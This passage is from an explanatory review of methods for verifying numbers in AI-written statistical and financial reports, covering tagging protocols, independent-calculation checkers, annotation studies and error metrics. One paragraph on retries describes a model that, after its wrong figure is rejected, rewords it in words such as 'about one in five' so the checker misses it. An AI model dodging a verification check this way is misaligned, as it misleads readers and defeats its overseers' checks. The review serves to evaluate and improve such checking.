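For the treatment rate, the indicator is the event rate, the entity is the treatment group and the time is the trial period. The stored value v\* is 14.8, the unit u is percent, and m holds metadata such as the dataset version. A separate verifier looks up the claim and compares v\* with the tagged number v. A policy sets which of four matching rules the verifier may use.

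| Rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = v\* | 14.8 for 14.8 |
| Rounded | v and v\* are equal after rounding both to d decimals | 15 for 14.8, with d = 0 |
| Alias | v × s = v\* for a permitted scale s | "1.2 thousand" for 1,200 |
| Tolerance | v is within max(δ, ρ × the absolute value of v\*) of v\*, and the text includes an approved qualifier such as "about" | "about 14.5" for 14.8, with δ = 0.5 |

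In the tolerance rule, δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a margin relative to the stored value. The larger of the two applies.

The display software marks a number as verified only if the match succeeds, so a number never gets the mark if it has no tag, has an unknown claim ID or fails the policy. The model can't add the mark itself, because the verifier ignores any tick or "verified" that the model types. Solatorio also proves that a correctly tagged number always passes if it satisfies the policy, and that a stricter policy never adds verified numbers.

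These guarantees are certain, but they follow almost directly from the design, because the verifier labels each number "unverified" at first and changes the label only when it finds a match. They establish only that a marked number matches some claim, which is a much narrower property than numeric fidelity.

In the sentence about treated patients, if the model tags 20.7 with the treatment group's claim ID, the check fails and the reader sees a warning. But the check doesn't compare the claim with the words around the number, so if the model tags 20.7 with the control group's ID, the number matches its claim and gets a verified mark even though the sentence is still wrong. The protocol attaches the claim's details to the mark, so a reader who hovers over it could discover the mistake.

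The matching rules also have gaps. Whole-number rounding would accept 14.8 in place of 15.3, because both round to 15. The alias formula accepts 1.2 for 1,200 whether or not the word "thousand" appears in the text. In the sample implementation, the unit sits outside the tag and the code compares only the value, so "5.9% lower" would receive a mark even when the difference is 5.9 percentage points. Developers could close all three gaps with stricter code.

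A policy can also be too strict. In the paper's demonstration, the stored growth rate for the Philippines in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%, and the exact-match policy flagged the model's 5.69%. The protocol covers only stored values, so a derived figure such as the trial's 28.6% would stay unverified unless the analyst had added it as a claim.

The marks are more useful when the model tags more of the numbers. Solatorio reports that early experiments gave "reasonable recall" but provides no figures. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* acknowledges that models may not follow the format even when told to, and gives no tagging rate either.

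The protocol has nevertheless been adopted outside the paper, although adoption is not evidence of accuracy. The World Bank has released *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* as JavaScript and Python libraries. Its open chatbot, *Data AI Chatbot*, offers PCN as an option, and the bank's own version, Data360 Chat, uses it for development statistics.

The closest available comparison is Lehmann and Werthebach's placeholder test, in which 75 of 1,150 letters had personal details outside the placeholders. Tagging numbers is a different task, so its error rate could be much higher or lower.

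Incomplete tagging is easier to handle in a report than in a live chat. As with placeholders, software can block publication of a draft until every number in digits has a tag or a person's approval. A missing tag then delays the report, but the number can't be published unchecked unless the model wrote it in words.

### When a model does the linking

Most existing text has no tags, so a checker has to infer the links. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses trained models to do this for answers about company reports. The system splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, such as plain numbers, comparisons and calculated figures. It finds the relevant evidence and labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formula templates, retrieves the inputs from the tables and redoes the arithmetic, allowing a difference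 of 0.5%.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It caught 90.2% of the unsupported claims (recall), and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were unsupported (precision).

Small errors were much harder to find. On 50 claims with values within 5% of the truth, recall fell to 71.4%. Most of the missed errors were differences of up to 0.3 percentage points or amounts of money off by up to 2%. With so few claims, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 82%. Explicit numerical thresholds raised recall on small errors to 89% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. If the rate started at the 6.1% reported elsewhere in the paper, it more than doubled.

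This trade-off should be milder for a structured record. A model that compares two passages may barely distinguish 14.6% from 14.8%, but code that has the right field can tell them apart as easily as 14.8 and 41.8. The risk is choosing the wrong field. Guo and colleagues' linking component scored 87.2% on a measure that combines missed and false links, and they estimate that about 13% of links are wrong. Their system had to search long filings, whereas the trial record has only 13 clearly labeled numbers.

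Hedged wording caused 52% of the false alarms. Another 31% came from restated figures, where a company had published both an original and a corrected value. Keeping only the current value in the source record avoids the second problem.

### Model judges and independent calculations

A quicker way to build a checker is to show another language model the evidence and the answer and ask it whether to accept the answer. Hall and colleagues compared this kind of judge with a system that works out the correct answer separately.

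VeriFin checks answers to questions about company filings using XBRL, a format that labels the figures in a filing so that software can read them. A language model first proposes which figures and formula the question requires. Other software then looks up the filed values and accepts the formula only if it comes from the question, the filing or a list of documented definitions. The system calculates the expected result, and a solver, a program that tests whether equations can all hold at once, checks the answer against it. VeriFin accepts the answer if it is consistent with the expected result, rejects it if it is not, and abstains if it can't establish the figures or the formula.

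The checker chooses the formula without using the answer under test. Otherwise, a wrong answer could lead it to a formula that happens to produce that answer.

The open model Qwen3-30B answered 600 questions. The judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. The table also covers a second set of questions, TAT-DQA, and a stronger model. Except for the 166, the judge's counts of correct answers are estimates from the percentages that Hall and colleagues report.

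| Model and questions | Judge: correct accepted | Judge: wrong accepted | VeriFin: correct accepted | VeriFin: wrong accepted | VeriFin: correct rejected | VeriFin: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 600 from filings | 166 | 87 | 304 | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B, 403 from TAT-DQA | about 270 | 44 | 196 | 0 | 73 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5, 600 from filings | about 554 | 1 | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
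| GPT-5.5, 403 from TAT-DQA | about 371 | 31 | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong with any of the six models or three datasets. This is strong evidence that checking answers by independent calculation is safer than having a model judge them. The drawback is much larger on TAT-DQA, where VeriFin abstained on about one question in five for both models and accepted far fewer correct answers than the model judge did.

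Abstentions were rare on the 600 questions partly because Hall and colleagues built the questions from calculations declared in XBRL filings, which are also one of VeriFin's main sources of formulas. Finding zero errors in 304 accepted answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%.

When a model makes few errors, most of a checker's rejections can be mistaken. GPT-5.5 apparently got only three of those 600 questions wrong. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers and 37 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were mistakes. In one of the false rejections that Hall and colleagues examined, the checker had compared a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026. A team that blocks every rejected report would therefore spend most of its time on good ones. Sending rejections to a reviewer makes more sense, provided the reviewer can see which field and formula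 the checker used.

Most of this is unnecessary for the trial. The record already contains the rates and differences, and the analyst can add the relative reduction, so the checker only has to link each number to the right field.

### Fixed rules and suspicious models

A checker can also test whether a report's figures agree with each other, for example whether the two event rates differ by the reported 5.9 points. This would catch a changed digit in any of those three figures, but not in the number of patients.

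In Panda, a program with 15 accounting rules raised no false alarms on 43 companies' clean statements but missed 47% of the 1,942 planted errors. It found every mismatch between two statements, because its rules covered those links directly, but only 31.0% of errors in sums within a statement and 14.2% of errors between years. With the strictest threshold, detection depended on whether the program had a rule for the altered field, and the size of the error made almost no difference.

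When Panda doubled the number of rules to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. Some of the new rules assumed that the visible items added up to the total, but the statements showed only some of the items.

Language models also flagged correct statements as wrong. Panda gave 14 models a checklist of accounting relationships and asked whether each statement contained an error. Nine of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 95% to 100% of the statements that had no errors. Their high detection rates are therefore little evidence that they can tell wrong statements from correct ones, since a program that flags everything also detects every error. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model with no false alarms, was older than several models that flagged everything.

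Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that the arithmetic was right in 39 of them. For example, the model added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion, but the statement did not list the other current assets. The checklist may have encouraged such conclusions, and Panda does not claim that the models would behave this way with every prompt.

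A model checking the trial report could easily make a similar mistake by subtracting 14.8 from 20.7, getting 5.9 and flagging the age-adjusted difference of 3.1 as wrong. The adjustment uses patient-level data that the record does not contain, so 3.1 cannot be calculated from the two rates. The checker should compare 3.1 only with its stored field.

### Invented figures in familiar phrases

Checkers that rely on the form of a number miss some unsupported content. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) sorts unsupported content in financial summaries by how hard it is to detect. Amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", are the easiest to detect because a pattern search can find them. Amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion", have to be compared with the source. The hardest group includes unsupported percentages and claims that imply a quantity without stating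 an amount, such as "maintained stable debt levels".

Researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 examples of financial writing and tested it on 240 texts. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, so any amount in their summaries had to be invented. The original model added a currency amount to 0.8% of those summaries, and the fine-tuned model added one to 96.7%. Training a model on a company's past reports could cause the same problem, although the study tested only one small model.

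The fine-tuned model often inserted the same figures regardless of the source. In one source, NVIDIA's data centre revenue had grown by 142%, but the summary gave growth of 13% and revenue of USD 1.3 billion. That revenue figure appeared in 14% of the model's summaries. A team that produces many reports can look for such errors by searching for figures that recur across unrelated reports.

Results for the texts that did contain amounts are less reliable. On excerpts from real company filings, the checker flagged 35% of the original model's summaries for invented currency amounts. Li and Liu say the flagged figures were correct and that their format triggered the search. The same fault could have inflated the fine-tuned models' scores on those texts. The paper also gives two overall rates for a version with extra training in calculation, 98% in the abstract and 90.8% in the tables.

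The search for implied claims had a similar weakness. It flagged 41.2% of the original model's summaries of one set of artificial texts, mostly because they repeated phrases such as "remained stable" from the source. Missed errors are harder to notice. Li and Liu acknowledge that an invented amount can pass if it happens to match an unrelated number in the source, as 20.7 does in the trial.

### What a second attempt can repair

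The obvious response to a rejected number is to ask the model to try again. Hall and colleagues tested this on wrong answers that VeriFin had rejected. In one version, the models received only a general request to revise the calculation. In another, they also received details of the failed check, which could include the filed values, the formula and whether the answer was too high or too low. The table shows the share of wrong answers that the models corrected on the questions from filings.

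| Type of retry | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-30B | Fin-o1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general retry | 23.1% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| One retry with details | 40.5% | 46.3% | 57.0% |
| Up to three retries with details | 55.6% | 47.7% | 69.9% |

Each row used a different selection of errors, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Specific feedback probably helps, but a large share of the answers remained wrong even after three attempts, which is a poor result given that the checker already has the filed values and the formula.

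If a number in the text is linked to the right stored value, code can correct it without a retry, though the sentence may still need rewriting. For example, changing 20.7 to 14.8 in "20.7% of treated patients had an event, more than in the control group" corrects the number but leaves the comparison false. If the link is wrong, an automatic repair will replace a correct number with an incorrect one.

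A model can introduce new errors when it rewrites a sentence to correct it. Guo and colleagues examined 300 rewritten claims and found new errors in 4.1% of them. In one, the model changed an improvement in operating margin from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1. The risk grows with the number of repairs, and 14.3% of answers with three or more rewritten claims had a new error. Rewriting the whole answer instead lowered that figure to 8.6%, but the sample was too small to confirm the improvement. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a second pass that checked and rewrote whole reports produced less consistent reports than any other method.

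Every repaired report therefore needs to be checked again in full. Even then, a model can pass by rewording a wrong number so that the checker misses it. If the checker keeps rejecting 20.7%, the model may write "about one in five treated patients", which is just as wrong but contains no digits. Limiting the number of retries, followed by human review, gives the model fewer chances to do this.

### What reviewers can add

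People do not reliably catch wrong digits. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues gave readers links from numbers to their sources, the readers worked faster but found no more errors. Mistakes in calculated figures are especially hard to catch because a reviewer has to redo the arithmetic.

Guo and colleagues tried their system with 24 analysts at a financial firm for four weeks, on 1,847 queries. The analysts most valued explanations that stated the exact conflict, such as a source giving $4.2 billion where the answer gave $4.8 billion. They strongly preferred references to a table cell over references to a paragraph. They reported 27 errors that the system had missed, 56% of which involved calculated figures. The true number could be higher, since the count includes only errors that an analyst noticed.

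The researchers worry that analysts who trust the system will check less for themselves, and they recommend regular spot checks. A verified mark could have the same effect. Solatorio warns that users may take it as a guarantee that the whole answer is correct, when it covers only the number.

Reviewers are more useful for the parts of a report that a number checker can't assess. A reviewer who knows the trial can see that "independently of age" does not fit the unadjusted difference, or that the report gives the 3.1-point difference without its interval. The missing interval won't trigger a retry, because every number in the sentence is correct. To catch it, the reviewer needs to see the source record as well as the report and any flagged numbers.

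## How numeric fidelity is measured

Checkers and reviewers look for errors in one report at a time. To choose between two ways of producing reports, a team also needs to know how often each one produces errors. Published studies give many error rates, but most can't be compared because the studies count different things.

Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, checked the numbers in summaries of companies' annual reports. The table lists their result with four others, two of which come from earlier studies that later papers cite.

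| Source | Error rate | Share of what | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, code-first pipeline | 0.7% | Numbers | A number that the source data did not support |
| Cao and colleagues, three models | 3.97% to 6.48% | Numbers | An invented, miscalculated, misrounded or misapplied number |
| Asgari and colleagues, cited by Williams | 1.47% | Sentences | Any hallucination in a clinical summary |
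| Fan and colleagues, free text | 5.9% | Trial reports | An invented statistical result |
| Kasner and Dušek, cited by *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* | 76% to 86% | Texts | At least one factual or semantic error |

One system could make errors in 6.5% of its numbers and in three-quarters of its texts, though the second figure sounds far worse. With 6.5% of numbers wrong, 20 numbers in each text and independent errors, about 74% of texts would contain at least one error.

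The measured error rate also depends on the rule for matching numbers. About 24% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries did not appear in the company's report, but the annotator judged only 3.97% of its numbers to be wrong. The missing numbers mostly came from rounding or simple arithmetic, so a program that required exact matches would have produced an error rate about six times as high. The report-writing system described in *Nomad* (2026) uses a more lenient rule. It searches for a number in every source the report cites and, if it finds no match, in the report's own earlier sections, so an invented figure can count as supported when the report repeats it.

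Some data are harder to describe than others. In the cross-domain study, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.12 errors per text when describing Wikidata entries and 1.05 when describing mobile phones. An error rate is therefore most useful for comparing systems that worked from the same records under the same rules.

### Numbers, fields and whole reports

Even within one experiment, the choice of denominator matters.

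| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Numeric error rate | Unsupported numbers ÷ all numbers in the text |
| Error rate per field | Wrong or missing fields ÷ fields the format requires |
| Error rate per report | Reports with at least one wrong number ÷ all reports |
| Coverage | Required findings stated correctly ÷ all required findings |

A schema fixes the denominator of the field rate, but the denominator of the numeric error rate depends on how many numbers the model writes. Cheng and colleagues exclude messages without numbers from the numeric error rate, so its denominator is different for each of their designs.

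A low numeric error rate can still leave many reports with a mistake. At 0.7% per number, the probability that a report with 40 numbers is free of errors is

(1 − 0.007)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.755

if the errors are independent. About 75% of such reports would be clean, and one in four would contain at least one wrong number.

In practice, errors often cluster. A model that swaps two groups may get four numbers wrong at once. If wrong numbers always came in fours and still averaged 0.28 per report, 93% of reports would be clean. Independent errors give close to the lowest possible share of clean reports for that average. The lowest is 72%, which occurs when no report has more than one wrong number.

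The 0.7% comes from short messages about sleep, so applying it to a report with 40 numbers is an extrapolation and may be optimistic. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that later parts of generated biographies were less accurate, which they attribute partly to early mistakes leading to later ones.

Models can rank differently depending on whether errors are measured per number or per summary. In Cao and colleagues' study, Claude 2.1 had a lower numeric error rate than GPT-4 (3.97% against 5.74%), but its summaries contained an average of 11.6 numbers, compared with 5.8 in GPT-4's. If errors were independent, about 37% of Claude's summaries would contain at least one wrong number, compared with 29% of GPT-4's.

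### Lowering the error rate by saying less

The easiest way to avoid wrong numbers is to write fewer numbers. GPT-3.5 put none in 831 of the 1,000 summaries it wrote for Cao and colleagues. Those summaries contain no numeric errors, but they are useless to someone who needs the figures.

Measuring coverage exposes this. *XQDT* (2026), which presents a metric for data-to-text systems, sorts facts into four groups: correct, incorrect, omitted, and extra, meaning that they have no counterpart in the data. It then calculates

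precision = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + omitted)

An incorrect fact lowers both precision and recall, an omitted fact lowers only recall, and an invented fact lowers only precision. If the list of facts contains only the required findings, recall equals coverage.

For the invented trial, an analyst might require ten figures: the two group sizes, the two event rates, the two differences, and the lower and upper ends of each difference's interval. A report that gives eight correctly, gets one wrong and omits one has a precision of 89% and a coverage of 80%. A report that gives only the two event rates, both correctly, has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 20%. The second report would rank higher on precision alone, even though it omits the age-adjusted result.

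*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) argues that most faithfulness scores measure only precision, and that precision and recall can rank systems in opposite orders. Recall is usually hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the facts a text could have included. With structured data, software can derive that list from the record. The analyst still has to mark which findings are essential, or a system could score well by printing every field.

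Real systems do trade coverage for accuracy. In the cross-domain study, a model trained on restaurant descriptions made few enough errors to be competitive on some simpler subjects but covered much less of the data. Saving the details behind each score also helps. The evaluation method in *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) logs every invented claim and omitted fact word for word so that a person can inspect them.

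*PlotPick* (2026), which tests software for reading numbers off charts, warns that recall alone rewards a system for producing many values, because some will match by chance. The paper's metrics also don't check the numbers' labels, so they wouldn't detect it if two groups' numbers were swapped.

Chance matches can badly distort a comparison between different kinds of reports. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) used a program to match figures in official and machine-written situation reports on three tropical storms to a stream of source material. When the researchers examined 25 matches from each kind of report, 24 were real for the machine-written reports, but only four were real for the official ones.

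### FActScore and SelfCheckGPT

Two widely used scores go beyond matching digits. FActScore splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A person or a model then decides whether a chosen source supports each fact:

FActScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

Min and colleagues developed FActScore on biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, excluding the 14.2% of requests it declined to answer. The paper states that the score measures precision, not recall.

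The score gives every fact equal weight, which is a problem for statistical reports. If a trial found that the event rate was 5.9 percentage points lower with treatment, a report might wrongly say, "The event rate was 5.9 percentage points higher with treatment." That sentence might yield three facts: the groups' rates differed, the difference was 5.9 points, and the treatment group's rate was higher. The first two are true, so the sentence would score 67% even though it reverses the trial's main result.

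SelfCheckGPT does not use a source at all. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model that knows a fact will repeat it when asked again, whereas its inventions will vary. Their method draws more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. In one version, a language model judges whether each new answer supports the sentence, and the score for sentence i is

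S(i) = (1/N) · Σ xₙ

Here N is the number of new answers, and xₙ is 0 if answer n supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the judge gives no usable verdict. A high score suggests a hallucination. Fan and colleagues used ten new answers and reversed the scale so that a higher score is better.

They applied both scores to summaries of the same 30 trials:

| Method | FActScore | SelfCheckGPT |
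|---|---|---|
| Second pass that checks and rewrites | 0.856 | 0.840 |
| Schema | 0.855 | 0.846 |
| Labelled evidence blocks | 0.855 | 0.796 |
| Instructions to be faithful | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Free text | 0.835 | 0.831 |
| Hybrid template | 0.770 | 0.812 |
| Claim-locked reporting | 0.552 | 0.974 |

Claim-locked reporting ranked first on SelfCheckGPT and last on the other score. It prints the same ledger each time, which almost guarantees both a high SelfCheckGPT score and reproducibility.

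Fan and colleagues explain the low FActScore with two examples. In one trial, the correct result was an increase from 2.77 to 5.76. The locked report gave both numbers in the right order but had no word such as "increased" to match the evidence, so it scored 0.00. In a trial of how the body processes a drug, the correct result was a decrease. A free-text report stated the opposite but scored 1.00 because all its numbers appeared in the evidence.

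These failures may be due more to this implementation than to FActScore itself. Min and colleagues' automatic version splits the text into facts and checks each one, while Fan and colleagues used a single call to a judging model per report. By the original definition, a reversed direction is an unsupported fact, so a careful judge should not give full marks to a report that contains one. The source was only a short passage from each trial, and the locked reports often included harmless details from outside it, which probably lowered their score too.

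Neither score reliably shows how often reports reverse the direction of a result. The labelled evidence blocks had the lowest SelfCheckGPT score, but a person reading the reports found the fewest reversals in them, apart from the locked claims. A team that needs the direction of results to be correct has to score it separately.

### Two small studies by human annotators

Human annotation is the usual standard for judging automatic scores, but studies that apply it to numbers tend to be small. In Cao and colleagues' study, the lead author annotated summaries of 20 reports, written by three models that are now several generations old. The study's percentages imply samples of about 250 numbers for each Claude model and about 120 for GPT-4. With a sample that small, GPT-4's true numeric error rate could plausibly be from 3% to 11%, so the study can't establish which model was best.

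The most common error in the study was a context mismatch, in which a real number describes the wrong thing, such as a $75 million profit reported as a debt. Invented numbers made up less than 1% of errors for every model.

Some of the study's classifications are debatable. It lists one summary's statement that subscriptions brought in 89% of revenue in 2018 as a context mismatch, but the statement is true, since the source gives 89% for both 2017 and 2018. The separate error types also add up to less than the reported totals for two of the three models.

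In Williams's study, one annotator rated 51 clinical trial summaries from 1 to 3. The average scores can't be converted into error rates. The average of 2.29 for numerical accuracy could mean that no summary had a clear numerical violation, or that more than a third did.

Williams also scored the outputs with a model that estimates whether the trial record supports each sentence. The scores correlated weakly with the annotator's overall ratings (0.30) and essentially not at all with the ratings for unsupported claims (−0.06), the most common problem. With 51 outputs these correlations are imprecise, but they give no reason to trust the score on unsupported claims.

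### How well models mark errors

Annotation by people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly give the job to language models. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with paid online workers who had passed a qualifying test. Both groups marked errors in 1,200 generated texts about weather, phones and football matches, and labelled each error by type.

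Models and people often marked different passages. The overlap between the marks of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and those of people was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people working on the same texts did not agree much better, and the strongest models mostly matched or exceeded the human level of agreement.

The researchers then judged a sample of the marks. They rated 49.5% of 216 marks by models and 45.3% of 108 marks by people as correct. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because half of their marks came from a harder task, detecting propaganda. The models' sample also included equal numbers of each error type, so rare types had more influence than they would in normal use. About half of the marks from either source were not fully correct, which makes a raw count of flagged errors hard to interpret.

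Model annotators sometimes marked correctly rounded values as misleading or reported that data were missing when they were present. Clearer guidelines should help with the rounding. Marking passages also works badly for omissions, because a missing interval leaves no text to mark. The main advantage of models was cost. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with people and $3.60 with o3-mini.

Newer models appear to be good at ranking systems, even if their individual judgments are unreliable. In the cross-domain study, three people checked 240 texts from four systems, and their ranking correlated with GPT-5.1's at above 0.90. The annotators agreed well on which facts were incorrect but much less on what was misleading or impossible to check. Most scope errors and misleading omissions fall into the misleading category. A model judge is therefore reasonable for comparing two versions of a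 reporting system but a poor basis for certifying a single report.

### What one run hides

Most of these scores come from a single output per input. If a model reverses the trial's result in one run out of ten, a test with one run has a 10% chance of catching the error, and a test with ten runs has about a 65% chance.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a realistic analysis of government appointments and ran each of 48 configurations ten times. The output nearly always had the right columns and data types, but the estimated relationship between the number of appointments and the reappointment rate varied in size and sign. Results differed even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from sampling. Most runs agreed that the relationship was not statistically significant, though a few could have led to the opposite conclusion.

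Results vary much more between runs on some tasks than on others. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, put 41 data science questions to GPT-4o 100 times each. On the hard questions about predictive modelling, its answers split almost evenly between full success and failure, so the result of a single run was largely down to chance.

Models newer than GPT-4o also vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed identical samples of simulated financial data and reached a yes-or-no conclusion. Two runs disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra.

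Variation between runs can also change which system ranks higher. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, and ran the whole evaluation three times. On one measure, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7%. A system that scored 65% every time would have ranked above it in the first run and below it in the other two.

Much of this variation comes from choices in preparing and analysing data, which a model doesn't have to make when it works from a finished source record. Its choice of findings and its wording can still change from run to run, as they did in Fan and colleagues' free-text reports.

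### A minimal test for a reporting system

To test its own system, a team can first freeze about 30 records, along with the prompt, model version and settings, so that every system works from the same material. The set should include results that show no clear difference, because they are common and easy to overstate.

Some records should contain planted surprises. In a copy of the trial record, the team could raise the treatment group's events from 61 to 91, so that the drug appears to do harm. They would also have to change the rate, differences, intervals and p-value to keep the record consistent. Other copies should lack a field that the report normally needs, such as the adjusted interval. The model should then state that the value is missing. *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which evaluates ways of answering questions from documents, includes unanswerable questions for the same reason and reports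 how often each system invents an answer.

Each record should go through the system about five times. Once those runs show how much the reports vary, adding records is more useful than adding runs. If all 150 reports from 30 records were correct, the true error rate per report could still be up to 2%, assuming the runs were independent. If errors depend mainly on the record, the 150 reports are closer to 30 independent tests, and the rate could be as high as 10%.

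The scores should stay separate, because a sentence can pass one and fail another.

| Score | What the report must get right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The number, after the agreed rounding | "61 of 421 treated patients" |
| Subject | The group, outcome, period and unit | "20.7% with treatment" |
| Direction | Which group did better | "5.9 percentage points higher with treatment" |
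| Scope | The conditions and limits of the analysis | "5.9 percentage points lower, independently of age" |
| Coverage | Every finding on the analyst's list | No mention of the adjusted difference |

Code can score values, and it can score subjects if each number is reliably linked to its field. Direction and scope usually need a person or a model judge. Evaluators should publish their matching rule with the results.

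Two systems are best compared record by record, by counting the records where only one of them failed. If system A alone failed on nine records and system B alone on two, equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. *Beyond Top-K* reports the smallest difference its test could detect, so that readers don't mistake a small test that found no difference for proof that the systems are equal.

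Finally, two people who know the subject should compare a sample of the reports with their source records, without knowing which system wrote them. The sample has to include reports that passed every automatic score, since errors that the scores can't detect will be in that group. If the reviewers find a result reported in the wrong direction in that group, the team should fix the score that checks direction and rescore all the reports before choosing a system.
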